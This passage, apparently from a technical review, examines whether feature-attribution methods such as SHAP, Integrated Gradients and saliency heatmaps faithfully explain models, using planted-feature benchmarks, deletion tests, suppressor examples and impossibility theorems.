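The high scores for the watermark may be correct even in networks trained without watermarks, because the AUROC figures suggest that these networks reacted to it. The three test sets contained the same photographs, so a network that ignored watermarks would have had the same AUROC on all of them. Instead, the AUROC of these networks fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the images had a watermark, and to 84.7 when it was mostly on dogs. The larger drop suggests that the watermark tended to push the output towards "cat", so a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

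The comparison between the other two groups is stronger evidence against the methods. The watermark barely changed how well the networks in the middle row told cats from dogs, while the networks in the top row depended on it heavily. The two groups' heatmaps were nearly the same, so an auditor could not have used them to find the networks that relied on the watermark.

This comparison has gaps too. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so they would have missed a difference in sign, such as watermark pixels that consistently pushed one group's output towards "dog". A steady AUROC also doesn't prove that a network ignored the watermark. The network may have used those pixels to reconstruct the picture underneath, in which case the pixels matter to the calculation even though they carry no information about cats or dogs.

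### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose a model has to predict y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It has two features, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where d is noise that is also 1 or −1 and is independent of y. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise.

| y | d | x₁ = y + d | x₂ = d | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
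| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model that uses only x₂ is right half the time, which is no better than chance. A model that uses only x₁ is right 75% of the time, because it has to guess whenever x₁ is 0. With both features, the model is always right. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in another feature.

In the second row of the table, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the gradient is (1, −1), so both features look equally influential. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, and SHAP when it fills in missing features independently all give (0, 1). They assign all the credit for a correct prediction to x₂, which carries no information about y. The version of SHAP that estimates missing features from the known ones gives (½, ½), so x₂ still gets half the credit.

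Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case. Here x₁ is the signal plus noise with standard deviation s₁, x₂ is pure noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear model is proportional to

x₁ − (c × s₁/s₂) × x₂

The weight on x₂ can be arbitrarily large. If x₂ records the same noise at a tenth of the strength, its weight is ten times that of x₁. Most of the methods that Wilming and colleagues analysed gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

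Suppressors also turn up outside toy formulas. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a blood test for diabetes taken after the patient has ignored instructions to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the noise, a reading of 125 could come from a diabetic who skipped breakfast or a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when C is high, and the Shapley value for a large breakfast is negative. Someone reading that score could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

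Researchers disagree about whether such scores are errors. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that they are, given what people use explanations for. A doctor who checks a model's reasons against medical knowledge, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, might reject an excellent model because it gives weight to breakfast. An auditor who finds a high score for sex in a hiring model might accuse it of discrimination, even though the model uses sex only to remove its influence from other features. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the true answer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) adopts a similar definition and finds that many popular methods perform poorly under it.

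Defenders of a nonzero score can argue that the model does use x₂, so a score of zero would misdescribe the function. With x₁ fixed, changing x₂ from −1 to 1 lowers the output by 2, and without x₂ the model makes mistakes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise holds that whether a change in importance caused by correlation is a distortion depends on what the measure is for.

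In the toy example, the formula depends on x₂, but the output always equals y in the data and so is statistically independent of x₂. The score for x₂ correctly describes the calculation, but treating it as information about y is an error. This error is easy to make because the explanation doesn't distinguish a suppressor from a feature that is statistically related to y.

Separating them requires information from outside the model. The Pattern approach relates each feature to the model's output separately, which gives x₂ a score of zero here. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem for non-linear models. But some features matter only in combination. If the task is to decide whether two coins landed the same way up, neither coin helps alone, so a method that checks each one separately would miss both. Martin and Haufe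 instead modify Shapley values using a diagram of what causes what. Their version gives breakfast no importance for diabetes, but the user has to know the causal diagram already.

### A test at the Bank of England

Correlated features cause trouble even when none of them is a pure suppressor. In June 2026, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino published *Explainability in machine learning*, which reports a test on artificial data with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The target was a weighted sum of the features, with known weights, plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, including a linear regression and a neural network, and compared the true ranking of the features with the rankings from four methods, including SHAP and LIME.

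When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then made the features mildly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.2, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. Over 500 runs, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the correlation was negative in some runs. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

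The test compares the scores with the formula that generated the data, not with the fitted models. If two columns are correlated, a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) may rely more on the one with the smaller true weight, and a faithful explanation should then rank that column higher. The low agreement may therefore come partly from the models. The result is still a reason for a bank to be cautious about using the scores to learn what drives defaults, but it is weaker evidence that SHAP or LIME misdescribes the model.

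### Planting a feature the model must use

To test faithfulness to the model, researchers have to be sure that the model relies on the feature they planted, which is not easy. For an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models with known relative importance of features and found that some methods were more prone to false positives than others. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) counter in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when both the object and the background in a picture predict the label, a network may use either one. A low score for the object could then be correct.

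Their solution was to destroy every other clue. They took photographs of pairs of bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds themselves were no help. Then they altered every image with one of the two new labels, by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. If a label keeps its original value with probability r, a two-class model that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

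max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, that is 50%. Of the 100 trained networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so they must have got almost all of their accuracy from the alteration.

A good explanation should therefore put nearly 100% of the total absolute score inside the altered region. None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would have put 40% there.

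The methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence. A network can learn to label a picture tern A if it has a watermark and tern B otherwise, so it identifies tern B by the empty corner where the watermark would be. Zhou and colleagues counted that corner as part of the correct answer, but heatmaps often missed it. LIME, for instance, can hide a watermark by greying it out but can't easily add a missing one. Making the alteration more visible helped consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. This is awkward for auditors, who most need help with artefacts they can't see themselves.

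Almost a third of the importance fell outside the altered region, and some of that may be accurate. A network can react to plumage in ways that shift its output slightly without changing the label, and a faithful score would reflect that. Still, a user who saw these scores would have no way to know that the network's accuracy came from inside the region.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested more directly whether their networks relied on a planted signal. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. After training, they added the signal to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class it was planted in. They called a network "spurious" if the prediction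 switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For hand X-rays, the heatmaps of networks that relied on the tag scored reasonably well, between 0.65 and 0.81 depending on the method. But heatmaps of normal networks on X-rays with the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though those networks did not use it. For dog photographs, plain gradients did even worse, scoring higher for networks that did not use the tag (0.76) than for those that did (0.71).

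The caveat from the cat and dog experiment applies here too, because the tag may shift a normal network's output without changing its answer. But the tag rarely changed a normal network's answer, and the heatmaps could still make the tag look like the reason for that answer.

Detection is harder when nobody suspects the signal. If an engineer looks only at X-rays without a tag, there is no tag for the heatmap to highlight. The blurred background was hard to detect with any method, even for someone who knew to look for it. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been told what to look for did not clearly reject the spurious networks with any type of explanation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown signals, and concludes more hopefully that some may.

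Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, developers train one that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. This test can expose a bad method with little effort, but a method that finds a watermark won't necessarily find a blur.

### Deleting the important features

Planted features require a specially trained model. Deletion tests, such as the blurring test of Binder and colleagues, work on any model. The tester removes features in order of score and records the output, which should fall quickly if the top features go first and slowly if the bottom ones do. A common summary is the average drop over L steps:

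[1/(L + 1)] × Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

where xₖ is the input after k removals and the sum runs from 1 to L. Testers then average the result over many inputs.

A tester can't remove a pixel without putting something in its place, and the replacement can change the result. Painting pixels black produces images unlike those the model was trained on, so the output may fall because the image looks strange rather than because it has lost information. Filling the gap from neighbouring pixels looks more natural but may restore some of the information the tester meant to remove. The shape of the mask can also be a clue, since a dog-shaped hole still indicates that the image contained a dog.

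In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried replacing deleted pixels with either the data set's average colour or random colours, using a network that classified small photographs. The choice significantly affected the measured quality of the heatmaps. They also found that the ranking of methods could change from one image to the next, and that different deletion measures did not capture the same thing.

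Deletion tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to masking. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present, and both are. Removing one changes nothing, so whichever feature is removed first wrongly appears useless. Suppressors cause the opposite problem if the scores are meant to identify features that are informative about y. In the toy example, deleting x₂ cuts accuracy from 100% to 75%, so scoring x₂ highly improves the test result even though x₂ carries no information about y.

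A test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with the strange images by including them in training. The tester deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training image, trains a new network of the same design on the results and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network was trained on masked images, a drop is better evidence that the deletion removed useful information. However, ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. If the original relied on x₁ and an equally good clue x₂ remains, the new network can use x₂ and be just as accurate, which makes a correct explanation look wrong. ROAR also needs a lot of computing, and it rates a method as a whole, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular heatmap.

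Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, keep the original network but change the values that replace deleted features. They first compute an adversarial copy of the input by shifting every feature a small, limited amount in a direction that increases the network's error. To "delete" a feature, they swap in its value from the copy. The result stays close to a real input but supports the right answer less well.

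Hsieh and colleagues also test the masking itself. A random ranking contains no information about importance, so deleting features from the top should have the same effect, on average, as deleting them from the bottom. Any average difference comes from the mask. AIM generally produced a smaller difference than setting features to zero or filling them in from their neighbours. It also ranked explanation methods most consistently between top-first and bottom-first deletion in 30 of 48 combinations of data and model. They note that consistency doesn't prove a ranking is right.

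Their results depend heavily on the mask. The table lists the explanation method that performed best under each mask. EEG is a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

| Data | AIM | Filling in from neighbours | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio, waveform | Gradient (absolute) | Integrated Gradients (absolute) | Integrated Gradients (absolute) |
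| Audio, spectrogram | SmoothGrad (absolute) | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by location | SmoothGrad (squared) | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad (squared) | Gradient times input (absolute) | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

The top explanation under AIM never matches the one under either of the other masks. AIM limits every feature to the same small change, so the effect depends mainly on the slope. That probably explains why its top explanations for audio and EEG are all versions of the plain gradient. Setting a feature to zero changes it by its whole value, so the effect depends on slope times value, which is closer to what Integrated Gradients measures. The masks may therefore measure different kinds of importance. If so, a better mask would not settle which explanation is best. Deletion tests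 on text also require choosing what replaces a missing word.

### Agreement with radiologists

In medicine, experts can mark the part of an image that shows the disease, which looks like a ready-made answer key. In a chest X-ray localisation benchmark, radiologists outline each abnormality, and software turns the heatmap into a region by keeping the pixels above some threshold. A common measure of agreement is

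overlap score = area in both regions / area in either region

If the two regions have 100 pixels each and share 50, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. A simpler measure is whether the heatmap's highest point falls inside the outline.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods in this way. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located abnormalities significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. These results are a good reason not to use heatmaps to show a doctor where the disease is.

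Overlap with the outline doesn't measure how faithful the heatmaps are, because the outline shows where the disease is, not what the network used. Suppose a network detects arthritis from a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight the tag and score zero for overlap, while one that highlighted the joint would score well and hide the fault. Even a network that uses only medical evidence may not need the whole outlined area. To recognise an enlarged heart, for example, it might need only the heart's edges and the width of the chest.

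High agreement can also be a coincidence. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue, as their watermark stood out from the photographs. A method that tends to highlight bright or sharply outlined structures will find such lesions whether or not the network relies on them. The same bias could make a method look more accurate than it is in tests that use artificial lesions, and they call for planted features that blend into the image.

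Haufe and colleagues add that a radiologist can also reject a correct explanation, because the network may be using a real pattern that medicine has not yet recognised. Agreement with experts therefore measures how plausible an explanation seems. A hospital that suspects its network relies on the tag can check more directly by covering the tag and running the network again.

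## What can be proved about SHAP and Integrated Gradients?

Covering the tag and running the network again answers a what-if question by experiment. Many users try to answer such questions from the importance scores instead. A loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that earning more would help, and an engineer who sees a score near zero for a watermark may conclude that the network ignores it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores don't justify either conclusion unless the user knows something else about the model.

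### Reading the scores as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a hypothesis test, which is a choice between two claims. Both claims are about how the output changes when one feature of a given input moves by up to some distance δ and the others stay fixed. In the recourse task, the user is looking for a change that would lead to a better decision, so they must decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. In the spurious-feature task, they must decide whether the output stays flat or varies noticeably.

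The user may apply any rule to the scores, such as answering "rises" whenever the feature's score is positive, and the rule may involve chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is for a class of models:

sensitivity = the lowest probability of answering "rises", over all models whose output rises

specificity = the lowest probability of answering "falls", over all models whose output falls

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Guessing "rises" with probability p, regardless of the scores, gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The two add up to 1 for any p, and this is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by random guessing.

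Their theorem applies to any method that satisfies both completeness (the scores add up to the difference from the baseline) and linearity. Linearity matters here for models that simply add up a separate function of each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For such a model, linearity requires each feature to get the same score it would get from its own function alone. If a model of house prices adds one amount for floor area and another for the garden, the garden's score shouldn't depend on the amount added for floor area. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

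The class of models also has to be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Networks with ReLU units compute functions of this kind. Under these conditions, every rule that uses only the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So no rule, however clever, comes with a better guarantee than a coin.

### One score, opposite effects

Even a one-feature model shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The output starts at 0, rises with a slope of 4 to reach 2 at x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −2 to reach 1 at the input. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, 1 − 0 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same score by averaging the slopes, ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2). The score is positive, yet raising x from its current value lowers the output.

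A network needs only two hidden units to compute this function:

f(x) = 4 × ReLU(x) − 6 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

If the second slope is −4 instead of −2, the output returns to 0 and the score is also 0. The feature looks unimportant, although any small change in it changes the output by four times that amount. The table compares these two models with two straight lines that have the same scores.

| Slope up to 0.5 | Slope after 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising x from 1 to 1.1 |
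|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Someone who sees only the score can't tell the first model from the second, since both score 1, or the third from the fourth, since both score 0. Two models that are identical near the input can also have any two scores, because changing the first slope changes the score without affecting how the model behaves around x = 1.

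The general proof follows the same plan. Suppose the model depends only on the feature in question and its output near the input behaves in any way we choose. By completeness and linearity, the feature's score is the output at the input minus the average output on the baseline. The function can take any shape away from the input, so we can raise or lower it there to give that average, and therefore the score, any value. We can set the other features' scores too by adding functions of those features that are flat near the input.

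One can then build two models with the same score for every feature, one that rises near the input and one that falls. A rule that uses only the scores must return "rises" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the inequality. The construction requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, since otherwise the average cannot be adjusted.

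Every score in the table is calculated correctly. The theorem shows that a user can't infer the effect of changing a feature from its share of the output, however carefully they read the scores.

### How often the scores mislead

A worst case could be very rare, but the two-segment model gives a sense of how often a score might have the wrong sign. If both slopes are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the score has the wrong sign when the first slope is steeper than the second and has the opposite sign, which happens a quarter of the time. With four equal segments, the sign is wrong a third of the time, and with ten, about 40% of the time.

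The more the output zigzags between the baseline and the input, the closer the sign comes to a coin toss. Real models don't zigzag at random, and the output of a lender's model may well rise steadily with income, so experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy on real data, including a table of wine quality ratings and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They computed feature scores for each network and compared them with how the network actually behaved. On both tasks, the tests based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing, judged by sensitivity and specificity together.

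They also checked accuracy, which can be deceptive. If the output rises in 80% of cases, a user who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time without looking at the scores. Once the researchers allowed for this, the tests based on scores did no better than guessing. These results are more worrying than the theorem for users of these methods, because nobody designed the networks to mislead. The experiments don't establish how SHAP performs on every kind of network, and they establish even less about the tree models common in banking.

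The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, since none of them is complete in general. They also start with an advantage on local questions. In the second row of the table, the gradient at x = 1 is −2, which is the right answer for small changes. SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the input, so its answer depends on how much noise the user adds:

| Standard deviation of the noise | SmoothGrad score at x = 1 |
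|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.96 |
| 1 | −0.15 |
| 2 | +0.41 |

These figures assume that both segments continue beyond 0 and 1. With little noise, nearly all the copies land on the falling segment. With a lot of noise, enough land on the rising segment to reverse the sign. Given enough samples, a version of LIME that adds the same noise to a numerical feature and fits a straight line has the same slopes. These methods can therefore answer the local question, but only if the range they treat as "nearby" matches the user's. The applicant may be thinking of a 1% pay rise or a new job, and none of the methods can detect which in advance.

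### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on the changes relevant to it. An applicant who wants to know how an extra 5,000 euros of income would affect the model's output needs one more prediction, with the income raised by that amount and everything else the same.

Checking whether the output is flat takes more runs, because the user has to search the neighbourhood. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect variation of size ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test with n queries can achieve

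specificity = 1

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The specificity is perfect because a flat model's output never changes. For example, if L = 4, δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, each query has at least a 2% chance of exposing the variation, so the probability of finding it is at least 87% with 100 queries and at least 99% with 228.

That takes little compute for one column of a loan application, but repeating it for all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit takes about 179,000 runs. Testing every combination of five values for ten features takes almost 10 million. The formula also requires a value for L, which for a large network may be unknown or so large that the guarantee is useless. Changing one feature alone can also produce an off-distribution input, as it can in SHAP.

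A list of scores still has one advantage over direct queries, since the user doesn't have to know what to ask. It can suggest where to look first, and the user can then test the suggestion. But a low score is a poor reason to skip a feature, as the last row of the first table shows.

### Why "SHAP cannot beat a coin flip" is wrong

Popular accounts tend to leave out the theorem's conditions. In *A PNAS Paper Proved SHAP Cannot Beat a Coin Flip*, Kessler (2026) estimates that companies may spend roughly $2 billion a year on scores "mathematically guaranteed to carry no more signal than random assignment". Kessler later concedes that the theorem describes a worst case and that many SHAP results are not random noise.

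The concession is correct, and it contradicts the estimate. Sensitivity and specificity are each defined as the lowest value over a whole class of models, so a single pair of models with equal scores and opposite behaviour is enough to make their sum at most 1. A rule could be right about almost every model trained in practice and still fail by this standard. The theorem is also about a model's behaviour near one input. SHAP scores are not guesses when the question is the one SHAP does address, how to divide the difference from the baseline.

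Knowing more about the model can also remove the problem. If the output always rises or always falls with income, whatever the other features are, the sign of the SHAP or Integrated Gradients score is reliable as long as the user knows whether the applicant's income is above or below the baseline. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, the user can also recover the slope by dividing the score by the feature's value. This is because, according to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and one further axiom equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for linear models.

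Models that add up separate curves, one for each feature, are an intermediate case. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, reports a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg presented a proof that Shapley values recover such models correctly. A single score can still suggest the wrong direction for a feature's effect, as in the one-feature example, but a plot of scores for many inputs traces out the curve. In that example the score is 1.2 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 1, so the plot shows the curve falling. However, getting the second score requires running the model at a second input, so this method partly relies on querying the model directly.

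When features interact, the explanation also has to include scores for combinations of features. Luxburg's result covers such explanations if they include combinations as large as any that the model uses. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations of all sizes. Hullman objects that the guarantees hold for models simple enough to need little explanation, and that for large networks an ordinary SHAP score averages over so many combinations that it may mean very little.

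Tree-based models also have this problem, although Kessler treats them as safe for SHAP. For example, a tree might output 0 when x is below 0.5, 1 when x is between 0.5 and 1.05, and 0.2 above that. With a baseline of 0, x has a score of 1 at x = 1, yet raising x to 1.1 cuts the output to 0.2. Other impossibility theorems concern different problems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with correlated features, and another theorem concerns the conflict between giving useful advice on recourse and staying stable when the input changes slightly.

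### Can an irrelevant feature get the credit?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a separate criticism of SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also drawing many of their examples from decision trees. They judge SHAP against a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

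Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example, a model with two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The SHAP calculation treats the four rows as equally likely. The average output is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, 1.25 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are known.

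Adding x₁ first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so the score of x₁ is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second has no effect, so its score is 0.25. All the credit therefore goes to x₂, even though x₁ alone determines the prediction.

Using a single baseline instead of an average doesn't prevent this. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) considers a model that outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and otherwise 2x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The formula x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂ produces the same outputs and is differentiable, so Integrated Gradients can be applied to it, and it also gives scores of (0, 1). The plain gradient at that point is (−1, 0), which correctly singles out x₁. As in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues,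 both methods fail because they average over the model's behavior away from the input, and opposite effects can cancel.

A larger example makes the consequences easier to see. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students it predicts none, except for those studying arts, where the number depends on whether they come from a city. The student in question is an honours student from a city who studies science. Two versions of the model differ only in their predictions for arts students who are not in the honours programme:

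| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for non-honours arts students, not from a city / from a city | 4 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
| Her score for being an honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Her score for coming from a city | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Her score for studying science | −0.5 | −0.22 |

Both versions treat her the same way, and in both the honours programme alone guarantees the prediction. Yet her honours status is the most important feature in version B and has no importance in version A. The difference comes from predictions about students who share neither her subject nor her programme.

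### How common is it?

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every four-variable function except the two constant ones. The most common problem on their list occurred in more than 99% of these functions, and another in only 1.9%. The most extreme problem, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, never occurred. This problem requires a feature or an output with more than two values, as in the examples above. The percentages are shares of functions, not of predictions, so they don't indicate how often a user would encounter these problems.

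*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) comes closer to that with two decision trees from published work. One diagnoses a disease from signs such as neck stiffness and vomiting, and the other judges whether a fruit is ripe. At least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant feature for 151 of the medical tree's 768 possible inputs (19.7%) and 82 of the ripeness tree's 486 (16.8%). The share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% in five decision diagrams, another type of model.

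For one patient in the medical tree, the absence of petechiae (small red spots on the skin) scored −0.14. This feature was irrelevant because the patient's age, together with either the absence of vomiting or the place of residence, guaranteed the diagnosis. Vomiting and residence scored only 0.04 each, so a doctor who went by the size of the scores would have ranked petechiae second, after age and ahead of both.

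All these calculations assume that every combination of features is equally likely, which would not be true of any real group of patients. SHAP scores depend on that assumption, so real data would give different percentages. The problem also occurs in models other than trees. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) describe a continuous function of two numerical features in which the relevant feature again scores 0 and the irrelevant one 0.5.

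### Is logical relevance the right standard?

The obvious defence of SHAP is that it measures something other than logical relevance. For example, a lender might approve anyone with collateral, and also anyone with both a job and savings. An applicant has collateral but neither a job nor savings. If all combinations of the three features are equally likely, the SHAP scores are 0.46 for the collateral and −0.04 each for the missing job and the missing savings. The job and savings are logically irrelevant because the collateral guarantees approval, but it is still sensible to say that having no job counted slightly against this applicant and that the collateral made up for it. Many non-zero scores for irrelevant features may be as harmless as these.

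The same defence applies to the student's score of −0.5 for science in version A. The average prediction is 17/12, or about 1.4, and learning only that someone studies science lowers it to 0.5. The score is correct as a comparison of her subject with others across the college.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two measures aren't comparable. They reply that a feature with no power to keep or change the prediction should have no importance, and that the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. This is persuasive for recourse. Moving to the countryside or switching to literature won't change the honours student's prediction, so an explanation that highlights her subject would mislead her about what to change.

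Relevance is less persuasive as a general definition of importance. It is all or nothing, so it doesn't distinguish a feature that determines most predictions from one that matters in a single unusual combination. It also depends on every possible input, including combinations that never occur. For numerical outputs, it depends on how large a change must be to count as a different prediction. In the first example, x₂ is irrelevant if a change of 0.5 counts. If only changes above 0.6 count, fixing x₂ = 1 keeps the output close enough to 1, and x₂ becomes relevant. The zero score for x₁ is harder to defend, since x₁ is relevant under either threshold.

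Some defenders appeal instead to SHAP's record. One paper, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues (2026), points to SHAP's contributions to discoveries in science and business, and to the more than 34,000 citations Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues rightly answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They also want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. But their criticism casts doubt on a conclusion only if that conclusion rests on the claim that a high-scoring feature determined a prediction, or that a feature with a score of zero didn't.

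### Changing the game

Létoffé and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the value function v, which fixes what each set of features is worth, and not to Shapley's rule for sharing out the total. They keep the rule and replace the average prediction with

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and otherwise 0

In the two-feature example, v is 1 for {x₁} and {x₁, x₂}, and 0 for the other sets, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Under this definition, a feature provably scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. An irrelevant feature scores zero because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the same value function, which is similar to one that Shapley and Martin Shubik used in 1954 to measure the power of voters. A feature's score is the probability that it completes a sufficient set when features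 are added in random order, much as a voter's power is the chance of casting the deciding vote.

The repair has drawbacks. The new scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They also always add up to 1 and don't reflect how much the output would change. An insurer who needs to explain a premium of 800 euros can't use them to divide the amount among the features. The new scores can also be harder to compute. For one family of logical circuits, efficient algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores, but Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the new ones is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for them.

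They therefore suggest sSHAP, a version that needs less computation. It replaces the model with one that outputs 1 when the prediction matches the original and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and sSHAP never did. This is not guaranteed in general, because the earlier results show that models with only two outputs can also have the problem.

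A newer tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores from the sufficient sets by sampling. For complex models, it can't check every possible input, so it counts a set as sufficient if no example in a sample contradicts it. This makes the calculation feasible, but an input outside the sample could still show that the set isn't sufficient.

Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top few features. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two, but their figures are more mixed. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers and about 0.7 for another small tree, but 0.2 or less for several larger models and zero for a network trained on MNIST. The two tools measure different things, so the low figures don't show which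 ranking is better, but they do mean that a user who wants to know which features guarantee a larger model's prediction can't substitute SHAP's ranking for nuSHAP's.

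## Why do two methods, or two runs, rank the same features differently?

Tools other than SHAP and nuSHAP also produce conflicting rankings. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use feature-importance methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

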